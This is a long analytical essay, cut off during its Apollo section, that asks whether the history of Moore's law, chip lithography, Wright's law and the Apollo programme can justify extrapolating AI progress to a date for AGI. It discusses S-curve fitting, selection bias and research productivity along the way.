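# What past technologies can tell us about the predictability of AI progress

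## The argument from past technologies

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the history of other technologies. Engineers fitted ever more components onto a chip for half a century, though they could never have listed all the inventions that the next few decades would require. Neither the people who promised a Moon landing in 1961 nor those who set out to fly in the 1890s could have listed all the inventions their projects would need. AI researchers today cannot say which technical steps lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to this argument, their ignorance is no great obstacle, because earlier engineers succeeded without knowing all the steps in advance.

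Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. When engineers began work on many technologies that later succeeded, they could not name the technical steps that would get them there.
2. They found the steps by iterated building: they made a working version, found where it failed, changed it and tried again.
3. Meanwhile performance improved at a fairly steady rate, even as the methods behind the improvement changed.
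4. AI researchers are in a similar position. They cannot name the steps ahead, but they build and test constantly, and their measures of progress have been rising.
5. So they will find a route to AGI that nobody knows today (the path claim).
6. So their measures will keep improving at about the past rate (the trend claim).
7. So AGI will arrive by about some stated year (the date claim).

The argument's main weakness is premise 4. "Similar" has to mean similar in whatever made the earlier efforts succeed, and the list doesn't specify what that was.

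One of the three conclusions can also be true while another is false. For example, engineers might find a route to AGI after forty years in which the measures hardly changed, which would make the path claim true and the trend claim false. Muehlhauser (2012) argues for advanced AI without relying on the trend claim. He does not assume that Moore's law (the doubling of components on a chip about every two years) will continue or that AI progress will accelerate. Instead, he looks for outcomes that several different paths could reach, as with the evolution of eyes.

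A trend gives a date only if we know how far away the goal is on the measure. Suppose a score doubles every year. If AGI corresponds to 100 times today's score, it is a little under seven years away; if it corresponds to 10,000 times, a little over thirteen. If the score leaves out something that AGI requires, the doubling gives no date at all. Extrapolation worked for chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could predict a date because Kasparov had a rating, so they knew what score a program had to reach.

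### Vinge, and the two camps

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made an early version of the argument in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote, and human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which nobody could foresee events (quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry). According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge held that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important". He was surer of the outcome than of any process that would produce it, which is the path claim in nearly pure form, and he gave no date more specific than "soon".

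Ten years later Vinge added the other two claims. In *Technological Singularity*, his 1993 talk for NASA, he concluded from the steady progress of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Predicting a date from hardware progress also requires assuming that enough hardware will produce the intelligence, and hardware progress is no evidence for that assumption. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), he treated the singularity as one scenario among several, though he still thought it the most likely one that was not a disaster.

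Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, start with Vinge and go on to argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technology has changed in the past and will change in the future. They think knowing how AI systems work does little to settle it. They call people who expect AI to alter society profoundly "transformationalists" and people who doubt that it can or will "skeptics."

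Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending on how certain its members are. Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini place Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in this group, and note that Kurzweil and Altman generalise from Moore's law to technology as a whole. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call the transformation likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the growth curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, fits a curve to much the same history as Kurzweil and finds that growth will level off. Strong skeptics, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

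Fisher and Severini say three questions divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, over what span of time prediction makes sense, and whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that slow it. They think none of the three can be settled by scientific proof. That seems too pessimistic about the last. Nobody can prove a future growth rate, but anyone can check how old extrapolations turned out. Fisher and Severini also require transformationalists who believe AGI is on the horizon to defend continued exponential progress. That is fair to ask of someone who names a year, but not of someone who makes only the path claim.

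### Exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, past a thousand after ten doublings. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts the same way and then flattens towards a limit. In its standard form the growth at each moment equals *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the present level, *k* the growth rate and *L* the limit. While *y* is tiny beside *L* the bracket is almost exactly 1, and what remains is the formula for an exponential. Here are three curves that all begin at 1 and double at each step to begin with:

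| Step | Pure exponential | S-curve with limit 10,000 | S-curve with limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After five steps, the curves differ by at most 3%, which a small measurement error would hide. Seven steps later, one curve is five times as high as another.

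Better data would not always help predict where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers growth that starts to slow only when it reaches half its limit. Below that point, curves with quite different limits are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Early data provide plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the limit.

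People fit S-curves to early data anyway, and they tend to underestimate how far growth will go. Sandberg and colleagues show that the fitted turning point tends to land close to the present and the fitted ceiling at around twice the present level. They cite a July 2020 forecast of 14.12 million total COVID-19 infections worldwide; by the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times that. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's methods, describes the same bias and advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling. In 2005, Modis himself expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

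The same problem arises with AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks each new model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's figures and dates the turning point to 6 June 2025. The newest model in the data came out that November, so the turning point falls within six months of the end of the data, which is about where such fits tend to put it whether or not growth is slowing. The paper acknowledges that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The curve itself therefore gives no better support for extending the exponential, and predicting when growth will slow requires examining what is producing it.

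### Trajectories and paradigms

The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A technological paradigm, such as the propeller or the jet engine, is the basic approach within which engineers improve a technology. It includes scientific principles, materials, and a shared sense of which problems are worth solving. A technological trajectory is the direction in which the technology improves while engineers keep to that approach. The microprocessor's trajectory has been toward more computing capacity from smaller parts.

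This distinction shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. An engineer working along a trajectory may not know the next fix, but she knows which quantity to improve and what would count as success. An engineer whose paradigm has run out knows much less. "They did not know the route" describes both engineers, but only the second is in a position like that of a researcher who suspects that AGI needs a new approach.

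Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves, but argues that total growth stays exponential because a new paradigm takes over when the last one stalls. Ge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a similar model. They treat AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for later training in step-by-step reasoning. Such a product can look exponential while new curves keep arriving, but it levels off when they stop. The two sides mostly agree that a single technology follows an S-curve, but disagree about whether a new technology will always take over.

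### Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to time, whereas under Wright's law cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright found this pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he attributed the savings in labour to better tools and workers' growing experience.

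The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives it as 1 − 2<sup>−α</sup>, where cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −α. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of about 0.32. At that rate, each further 20% cut in cost requires as many new units as all producers have made so far. If the thousandth unit costs 100, the two-thousandth costs 80, the four-thousandth 64 and the eight-thousandth about 51.

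When cumulative production grows exponentially, the two laws fit the same data. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls 20% every two years, and the fall can be attributed to either time or production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that cumulative production usually does follow a smooth exponential, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart in practice. They make different predictions once annual output stops growing. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year doubles its cumulative production at the end of years two, four, eight and sixteen, so each 20% cost reduction takes longer to arrive than the last. This matters for the trend claim because progress that seems to depend on time may really depend on effort, which can level off.

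### Selection bias

Even if we understood the famous cases perfectly, we would not know how typical they are. Suppose 100 teams pursue ambitious goals without knowing how to reach them, and ten succeed. A historian who writes up only those ten will find that every team succeeded without knowing the way at the start, even though the success rate was one in ten. This error, selection bias, arises when the histories examined are mostly successes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans have both compared AI to Apollo, but hardly anyone compares it to the flying car. The choice of measure and starting year can introduce the same error within a single history.

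### Six questions for each history

Comparing histories is still worthwhile if one asks what the successes had that the failures lacked. Six questions cover most of it.

One question to ask about a past technology is whether there was physical reason to think it possible. Repeated building and testing can achieve only what is physically possible, so it will never produce a perpetual-motion machine. Physics can also show how large an advance would be. For example, comparing the mass of a uranium nucleus with the masses of its fragments shows how much energy fission releases, which nobody could have learned by extrapolating from improvements in chemical explosives. For AGI, the usual evidence of possibility is the human brain, though some philosophers, including John Searle, deny that this evidence carries over to machines.

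Without a measure of progress, a team cannot tell a useful change from a useless one, and the claim that progress follows a trend has no content. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found regular trends in hardware and chess but no metric for progress towards general machine intelligence. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a broader metric, and researchers still argue over it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats measuring by human working time as the key idea, then refits METR's data with new models to criticise the resulting plot.

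Technologies improve faster when tests are quick and cheap. Suppose each round of building and testing removes a tenth of the remaining faults. After five rounds, 59% of the original faults remain, and after fifty, about 0.5%. A team that can test every week finishes fifty rounds in a year, while a team that needs two years and a new machine for every test would take a century.

A steady curve of progress can depend on spending that nobody could sustain for another decade, and the curve itself doesn't show this. If each step costs twice as much as the one before, for example, ten steps together cost 1,023 times as much as the first alone.

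Past technologies differ in whether each step paid for itself. A government can fund a project for years with nothing to sell, but progress then depends on its willingness to keep funding it. When customers buy every intermediate version, the sales finance the next one, and the work can continue if a backer withdraws. But the technology then develops in the direction customers want, which may not be the direction the forecaster expected.

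A technology was more likely to succeed if there were several independent ways to build it. Four independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, give a 76% chance that at least one works. If all four depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance can fall close to 30%, however many laboratories are at work.

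## Moore's law and the routes that were not yet known

Of the technologies cited in this debate, the microchip has the longest run of steady progress and some of the best records. In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Moore (1965) replied in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling roughly every year, and that he saw no reason for this rate to change for at least ten years.

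Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. The most economical chip is therefore somewhere in between, and in 1965 it had about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

Moore had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His trend line starts from a single transistor in 1959, and doubling that every year gives 64 components in 1965 (2<sup>6</sup>) and 65,536 in 1975 (2<sup>16</sup>). Ten doublings from the 50 components he reported would have given only 51,200. His own guess for 1970 was about half the line's value for that year.

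The article is weaker evidence for the path claim than its reputation suggests, because Moore knew much of the route for the decade he was forecasting, and the harder unknowns came later. Existing tolerances allowed 500 components per linear inch, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. He wrote that reducing defects would take only engineering effort, not fundamental research.

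By 1975 the most complex chip, a memory device, held about 32,000 components. That is nine doublings from 64 instead of ten, which is also the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then took the curve apart to see what had produced it:

| Source of growth | Contribution, 1959–1975 | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|
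| Larger chips | 20-fold | Same trend for several years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | Same trend |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | about 100-fold | At most another fourfold |

These factors multiply to about 64,000. Cleverness included removing the idle area between components, and the newest memory chips had almost none left. Without the contribution from cleverness, growth over the sixteen years would have been 640-fold, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore suggested a doubling every two years, and expected this slower pace to arrive by about 1980.

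The slowdown came immediately, not a few years later as Moore had predicted. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, blames the error on "too much information". Intel, his company by then, had denser memory chips of the same type nearly ready, so he assumed that the fast pace would last a few more years. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging were erasing stored bits. This type of chip was especially sensitive to them, and the denser versions never became commercial products. Moore got the new rate roughly right by asking what was producing the growth, but he got the date wrong because he counted on chips that had not yet been released.

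### Heat, and the end of faster clocks

In 1965 Moore also considered whether tens of thousands of components would overheat a chip. He answered that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the scaling rules for transistors about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) in size. Engineers call these rules Dennard scaling.

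If engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor *k*, the electric fields inside it stay the same, so it works as before. But it switches *k* times as fast, takes up 1/*k*² of the area and uses 1/*k*² of the power. If *k* is 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same space, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip runs no hotter. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calls these properties "very convenient". For about thirty years, shrinking transistors in this way made chips denser, faster and cheaper.

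Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) attributes the end of Dennard scaling to two limits. The first was that engineers struggled to lower the voltage below about one volt, because a transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt by which designers lower the transistor's switch-on threshold. The second was that the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

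A comment in an online discussion, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, says that engineers knew of the limits long before they became critical, but were much less certain whether anyone would find a way round them. It points out that Dennard's own 1974 paper had warned about the leakage.

Rambus, a chip technology company, reports a consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007, but buyers could already see a slowdown in the processors on sale before then. A reader commenting on *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a 2005 blog post by the economist John Quiggin, observed that Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, only about a quarter faster than its best two years earlier.

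Engineers found ways to keep shrinking transistors. In 2007 they replaced the old insulator with materials such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect. Later they raised the transistor's channel into a fin, so that the gate could control it from three sides, and then split it into stacked sheets that the gate surrounds completely. But clock speeds never returned to their old growth, even though the same companies worked on both problems with the same money and often the same people. Manufacturers instead put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work.

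### Printing finer lines

Chip makers print their patterns with light. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is about *c* × *λ*/*NA*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *NA* (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and *c* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for closely repeated lines. *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law*, by ASML, the company that makes the most advanced printing machines, lists the move to shorter wavelengths as one of the main ways lines became finer.

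In 1995 Moore could not see how conventional optics would print lines narrower than 0.18 micrometres. He added that some people, himself included, had said the same about one micrometre. In a later interview with Scientific American, he said that engineers had pushed optics further than he would ever have imagined.

Chip makers improved lithography, the printing of circuits with light, by a different route from the one they had planned. Around 2000 the industry was using lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and preparing to move to 157. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light at 157 nanometres, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, and suppliers struggled to grow crystals that were large and uniform enough. In 2002 Burn Lin of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC argued for keeping the old lasers and putting water between the lens and the silicon, a method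 microscope makers had used since the nineteenth century. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of 1.44, so 193 nanometres becomes 134, which is shorter than 157. Intel dropped 157 nanometres from its plans in 2003, and the rest of the industry switched to this method, called immersion.

Extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, took far longer. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, and nearly everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine must therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, so less than 3% survives ten reflections. To produce enough light, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. Under plans from around 2000, factories would have used EUV before 2010, but Samsung and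 TSMC only began mass production with it in 2018 and 2019.

While EUV was delayed, chip makers printed finer patterns with immersion machines by exposing each layer two or more times, which was slow and expensive. A forecaster in 2000 could have correctly predicted that chip makers would find some way to print finer lines, but would probably have got the method or the date wrong.

### The roadmaps, and whether the law fulfilled itself

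A new light source is useless without a light-sensitive coating that responds to it, masks that carry the pattern, and instruments that can find the defects. Different companies make these. A company that is ready two years before the others earns nothing until they catch up, and a company that is late delays the rest.

The companies dealt with this by agreeing on dates. According to Semiconductor Digest, the Semiconductor Industry Association built forecasts like Moore's into its National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 1994. The effort became international a few years later. For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap's tables gave the line width, alignment accuracy and many other values that manufacturers would need to stay on the curve. Red cells marked values that nobody yet knew how to achieve in manufacturing, and a few years out, so many cells were red that engineers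 spoke of a "red brick wall". In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said that staying on plan was a matter of "putting the track ahead of the train".

These tables are probably the best written evidence for the argument's first premise, that engineers could not name the steps ahead. But each red cell still contained a numerical target, so the engineers working on it knew exactly what the missing invention had to achieve, while someone looking for a new paradigm has much less to go on.

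The industry seems to have kept to Moore's law partly because everyone had agreed to. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, notes that people were already calling it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In the late 1990s manufacturers began releasing new generations every two years instead of every three, apparently because each was trying to beat the dates in a document that its rivals had also read.

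Belief in the law doesn't fully explain the trend, though. The doubling began in 1959, before the law existed. According to Moore, line widths shrank at almost the same exponential rate for 35 years, most of them before the first roadmap. Clock speeds provide a fairly clean test. The 2001 international roadmap projected chips running at nearly 7 gigahertz in 2007 and nearly 29 in 2016. The same companies had agreed to those figures too, but desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz. Suppliers can use a shared target to plan when to be ready, but agreeing on one doesn't lower the voltage at which a transistor works.

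The law has also survived because people kept changing what it meant, which made it hard to prove wrong. Mollick (2006) finds it odd that the law is known as "the only stable ruler" in the business, since Moore himself changed the doubling time after ten years. By 1995 Moore was joking that the name covered almost anything about semiconductors that made a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

### What each doubling cost

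In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of the thing researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. For chips, they assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years under continuous compounding. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending at chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives how many such workers the money could have hired.

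The growth rate stayed the same between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half about every ten years.

The figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because some of the extra research money went into lower power consumption, design software and many new kinds of products rather than density. But a lot of spending would have to be misattributed to explain away a factor of 18. This is a problem for anyone extrapolating Moore's law, because the curve looks the same in 1975 and 2010 even though an engineer's work contributed many times more to the growth rate in 1975.

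Equipment costs also rose. Moore recalled that a typical machine for Intel's first factory in 1968 cost about $12,000, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of 1995, which is a doubling about every three years. *Moore's law thrives* (Laser Focus World, 2003) reported from a conference that $50 million for an EUV machine and $6 million for a set of masks looked like the limit. Chip makers are now buying the newest EUV machines for more than $350 million each.

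Moore extrapolated semiconductor sales as a share of world output. The share had been about 0.1% in 1986, and on the same trend it would reach 1% in 2005, 10% in 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. He said the growth clearly had to level off, and that a share much above 1% would surprise him. He was right, as sales of about $630 billion in 2024 were roughly 0.6% of world output. The industry's share fell behind the trend decades ago, yet the number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling about every two years. A technology can evidently keep improving long after the growth in its sales has slowed.

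AI developers depend much more heavily on growth in spending than on better chips. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that the computation used to train the largest AI models had been doubling every six months, or growing 16-fold every two years. Better chips account for a factor of two, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of eight. Even if Moore's law continued perfectly, it would sustain only one in four of these doublings.

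### Density, speed and cost today

Harper's *Change that's too fast for humans* gives a typical popular account of the trend. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, and Nvidia's GeForce 5090 had 92.2 billion in 2025. Over the whole period, the count doubled every 2.1 years on average, so Moore's law appears to still hold.

The last step is misleading. The M1 measures about 119 square millimetres and the Nvidia chip about 750. Transistor count rose nearly sixfold and area rose slightly more than sixfold, so the 2025 chip is actually a little less dense than the 2020 one. They are different kinds of chip, and Nvidia did not use the densest process available, but this is exactly why a list of record transistor counts says little about shrinking. The manufacturers' published specifications give these rates:

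| Measure | Start | End | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 2,300 (1971) | 92.2 billion (2025) | 2.1 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre, same chips | about 190 | about 123 million | 2.8 years |
| Clock speed to 2004 | 0.74 megahertz (1971) | 3.8 gigahertz (2004) | 2.7 years |
| Clock speed since 2004 | 3.8 gigahertz (2004) | 6.2 gigahertz (2024) | 28 years |

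Transistor density is still improving, but slowly. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and reports a gain of about 15% for a typical mix of circuits over its version from two years earlier. At that pace, density doubles in about ten years. Memory cells have shrunk more slowly. They stayed the same size between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre one, then became somewhat smaller in the 2-nanometre generation. The generation names are misleading, since no part of a "2-nanometre" transistor has to be two nanometres long, and neighbouring gates are more than 40 nanometres apart.

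The fall in cost per transistor has slowed more than any other trend except clock speed. Moore estimated that the cost fell about ten-million-fold from 1960 to 1995. According to figures Milind Shah of Google presented in 2023, it had hardly fallen since the chip generation of about 2012. For the newest chips it may be rising. Estimates in the trade press put TSMC's price for a 2-nanometre wafer 10% to 50% above that of the previous generation. The new wafer holds 15% more transistors, so each would cost between 4% less and 30% more. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The law no longer holds by that definition, but it still does if we count only the transistors in a product, especially as manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package.

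Users may see a different rate of improvement. Another reader of Quiggin's 2005 post, who had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years, reported that the work had doubled in speed about every ten years, because memory and disks had not kept up with processors. AI has fared better. Its calculations divide easily among thousands of processing units, and developers have gained a lot by using less precise arithmetic, neither of which requires smaller transistors.

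### What people have built on the law

Ray Kurzweil treated Moore's law as the latest part of a longer trend. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy and found steady exponential growth through a century and five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one neared its limit, another took over. In 2005 he expected carbon nanotubes to come next.

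Twenty years later, nanotubes are still in the laboratory and computers still use silicon chips. Engineers improved those chips further than most people expected, using hafnium-based insulators, fin-shaped transistors, immersion lithography and extreme ultraviolet lithography. This supports Kurzweil's general claim that computing would keep getting cheaper, but not his explanation, since the shift to a new technology that he predicted did not happen. His evidence for such shifts is four cases, all chosen after the fact from the one line of technologies that led to today's computers.

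Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that a series of S-curves can itself flatten out. Kurzweil answers such objections by saying that physical limits exist but are extremely far away. Readers debating *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, reported that Kurzweil had said on the radio that computing is "limited, but it's not very limiting". They also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

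Kurzweil has the stronger argument on whether more progress is possible, but Lloyd's calculation has no bearing on how fast it will be. The physical limits were distant in 2004 too, but clock speeds stalled anyway because of a leak in one kind of transistor. Modis can't say where the curve should flatten, for the same reasons that any early fit of an S-curve is unreliable.

Sceptics have also extrapolated badly. Quiggin's review repeated the common warning that, on present trends, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. But doubling the density of transistors shrinks their width by a factor of only 1.4. Lines were then 65 nanometres wide, and 15 years of Moore's law would reduce them to about 5 nanometres, or some twenty atoms. He also noted that industry plans reached only two or three generations ahead, but they always had. Moore said in 1995 that he had never been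 able to see further than that in any detail.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman applied the idea to prices in general. He argued that AI would do more and more of the work that goes into goods and services, so their prices would fall, and he asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in cost every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after twenty years. If labour accounts for 60% of a product's cost, removing all of it lowers the price by 60% once. To lower the price further, machines must also make the materials and energy cheaper, and nobody can manufacture more land in the places where people want to live. Altman himself proposes taxing land because it is scarce. Chips could keep halving in price because everything about them improved as they got smaller, which Moore called an exception to Murphy's law, but houses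 don't improve as they shrink.

Quiggin's objection to Kurzweil is economic. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprints the 2005 review because he thinks its analysis fits the current debate. He asks how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the quantity and total spending stays the same. Small differences from 1 compound, so after ten halvings of the price, spending is four times as high if the elasticity is 1.2 and a quarter as high if it is 0.8.

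If the figure is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy and overall growth moves towards computing's rate. Quiggin's example is communications, where he puts technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and about 70% a year once the signals became digital. If it is below 1, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy continues as before. He judges the true figure to be slightly above 1. He also suggests that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying computing power, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in results.

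In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks the same question about AI. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other fields alone, he expects investors to lose most of what they have put into data centres. He finds this a bit more plausible than the alternative at present, though "no one can tell for sure". We can't infer from this argument whether AGI is coming, as Quiggin more or less grants when he says that superintelligent agents would take over the economy. But the argument does bear on the trend claim, because if demand for AI turned out to be inelastic, each fall in price would shrink the revenue that developers need for the next, more expensive model.

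### The six questions

Chip engineers had good physical reason to think they could keep shrinking transistors. In 1975 Moore could point out that transistors were still far from the limits set by the charge of the electron and the size of atoms, and work out roughly how much room remained. Engineers also had a measure that nobody disputed, since anyone with the design could count the components.

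Tests were slower and more expensive than they are in software. A wafer takes months to go through a modern factory, and in the early days some ideas could not be tried with the equipment available. According to Moore, Fairchild had to wait a couple of years to make Jean Hoerni's flat "planar" transistor, the starting point of Moore's trend line, because it needed four masks and the company's camera had only three lenses. The amount of data from each experiment made up for this, since one wafer carries hundreds of chips and each comes out slightly different.

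Funding for chip development continued for sixty years. It came at first from military buyers and the Apollo programme, which would pay for small, reliable circuits before anyone else did. After that, nearly every generation of chips paid for itself. Customers in what Moore called "a fantastically elastic market" wanted each new chip for its own sake, without having to believe in a distant goal. A project that is worthless until it is finished has no such income.

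When one route closed, the industry had others, most clearly when immersion lithography replaced 157-nanometre lithography. It has fewer alternatives now. The number of companies that can make the most advanced chips has fallen from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three today (TSMC, Samsung and Intel), and all three buy their EUV machines from ASML, the only company that sells them.

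## Apollo: what was known and unknown in 1961

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite Apollo. In 2015 Demis Hassabis said at a Google event that he had founded the AI laboratory DeepMind as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", IBTimes UK reported. He had more than 100 researchers with doctorates, and their mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else".

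Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024) that AI lacks the kind of theory Apollo had. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, he writes, and Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their calculations. AI researchers don't know why large language models work so well or how far they can improve. In his analogy, they can see the rocket going up, but "we don't know how far away the moon is". Evans thinks the models may reach AGI anyway, so he objects mainly to predictions of when it will arrive, rather than to the claim that current methods could lead to it.

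### What was settled when Kennedy spoke

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. By then NASA had put only one astronaut into space, three weeks earlier, for 15 minutes. Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for NASA's crewed flights, was "aghast" when he heard the speech, according to *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), a history of how NASA chose its flight plan.

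Much of the physics was old. Astronomers knew the distance to the Moon and how it moves, and anyone could calculate that a spacecraft must reach about 11 kilometres a second to get there. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation for the fuel in 1903:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total change in speed of roughly 4 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 3 kilometres a second, the craft must start out about 3.8 times as heavy as it ends, so each tonne that makes the round trip needs nearly 3 tonnes of fuel. The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in 1959, which showed that a rocket could reach it.

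Few engineers knew this physics. Hansen reports that when researchers at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia turned to spaceflight after the first Sputnik, they found only one useful book on orbits in their library, from 1914. They taught themselves from it and were soon working out routes to the Moon. This supports Evans, since a textbook older than the liquid-fuelled rocket was still good enough to plan with, whereas AI researchers have no such book.

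Other questions were open in May 1961, and most of them needed an experiment:

| Open question | What answered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which flight plan should NASA use? | Design studies | 1962 |
| Would the main engine burn steadily? | About 2,000 test firings | 1962–1966 |
| Could people live in space for the length of the trip? | Two weeks in orbit on Gemini 7 | 1965 |
| Could two spacecraft meet and dock? | Gemini 6A and Gemini 8 | 1965–1966 |
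| Would the Moon's surface support a lander? | The robot landers Luna 9 and Surveyor 1 | 1966 |
| Would the heat shield survive a return from the Moon? | The uncrewed Apollo 4 | 1967 |

The first two came closest to stopping the programme, and engineers solved them in quite different ways.

### Three ways to land

NASA's default plan in 1961 was direct ascent, in which a single rocket would send a spacecraft straight to the Moon, and the whole craft would land and take off again. This avoided the difficulty of having two spacecraft meet in space, but it required a rocket, called Nova, with about 12 million pounds of thrust, which NASA's *60 years ago* puts at nearly twice that of the Saturn V that eventually flew. Most engineers thought Nova would take too long to build.

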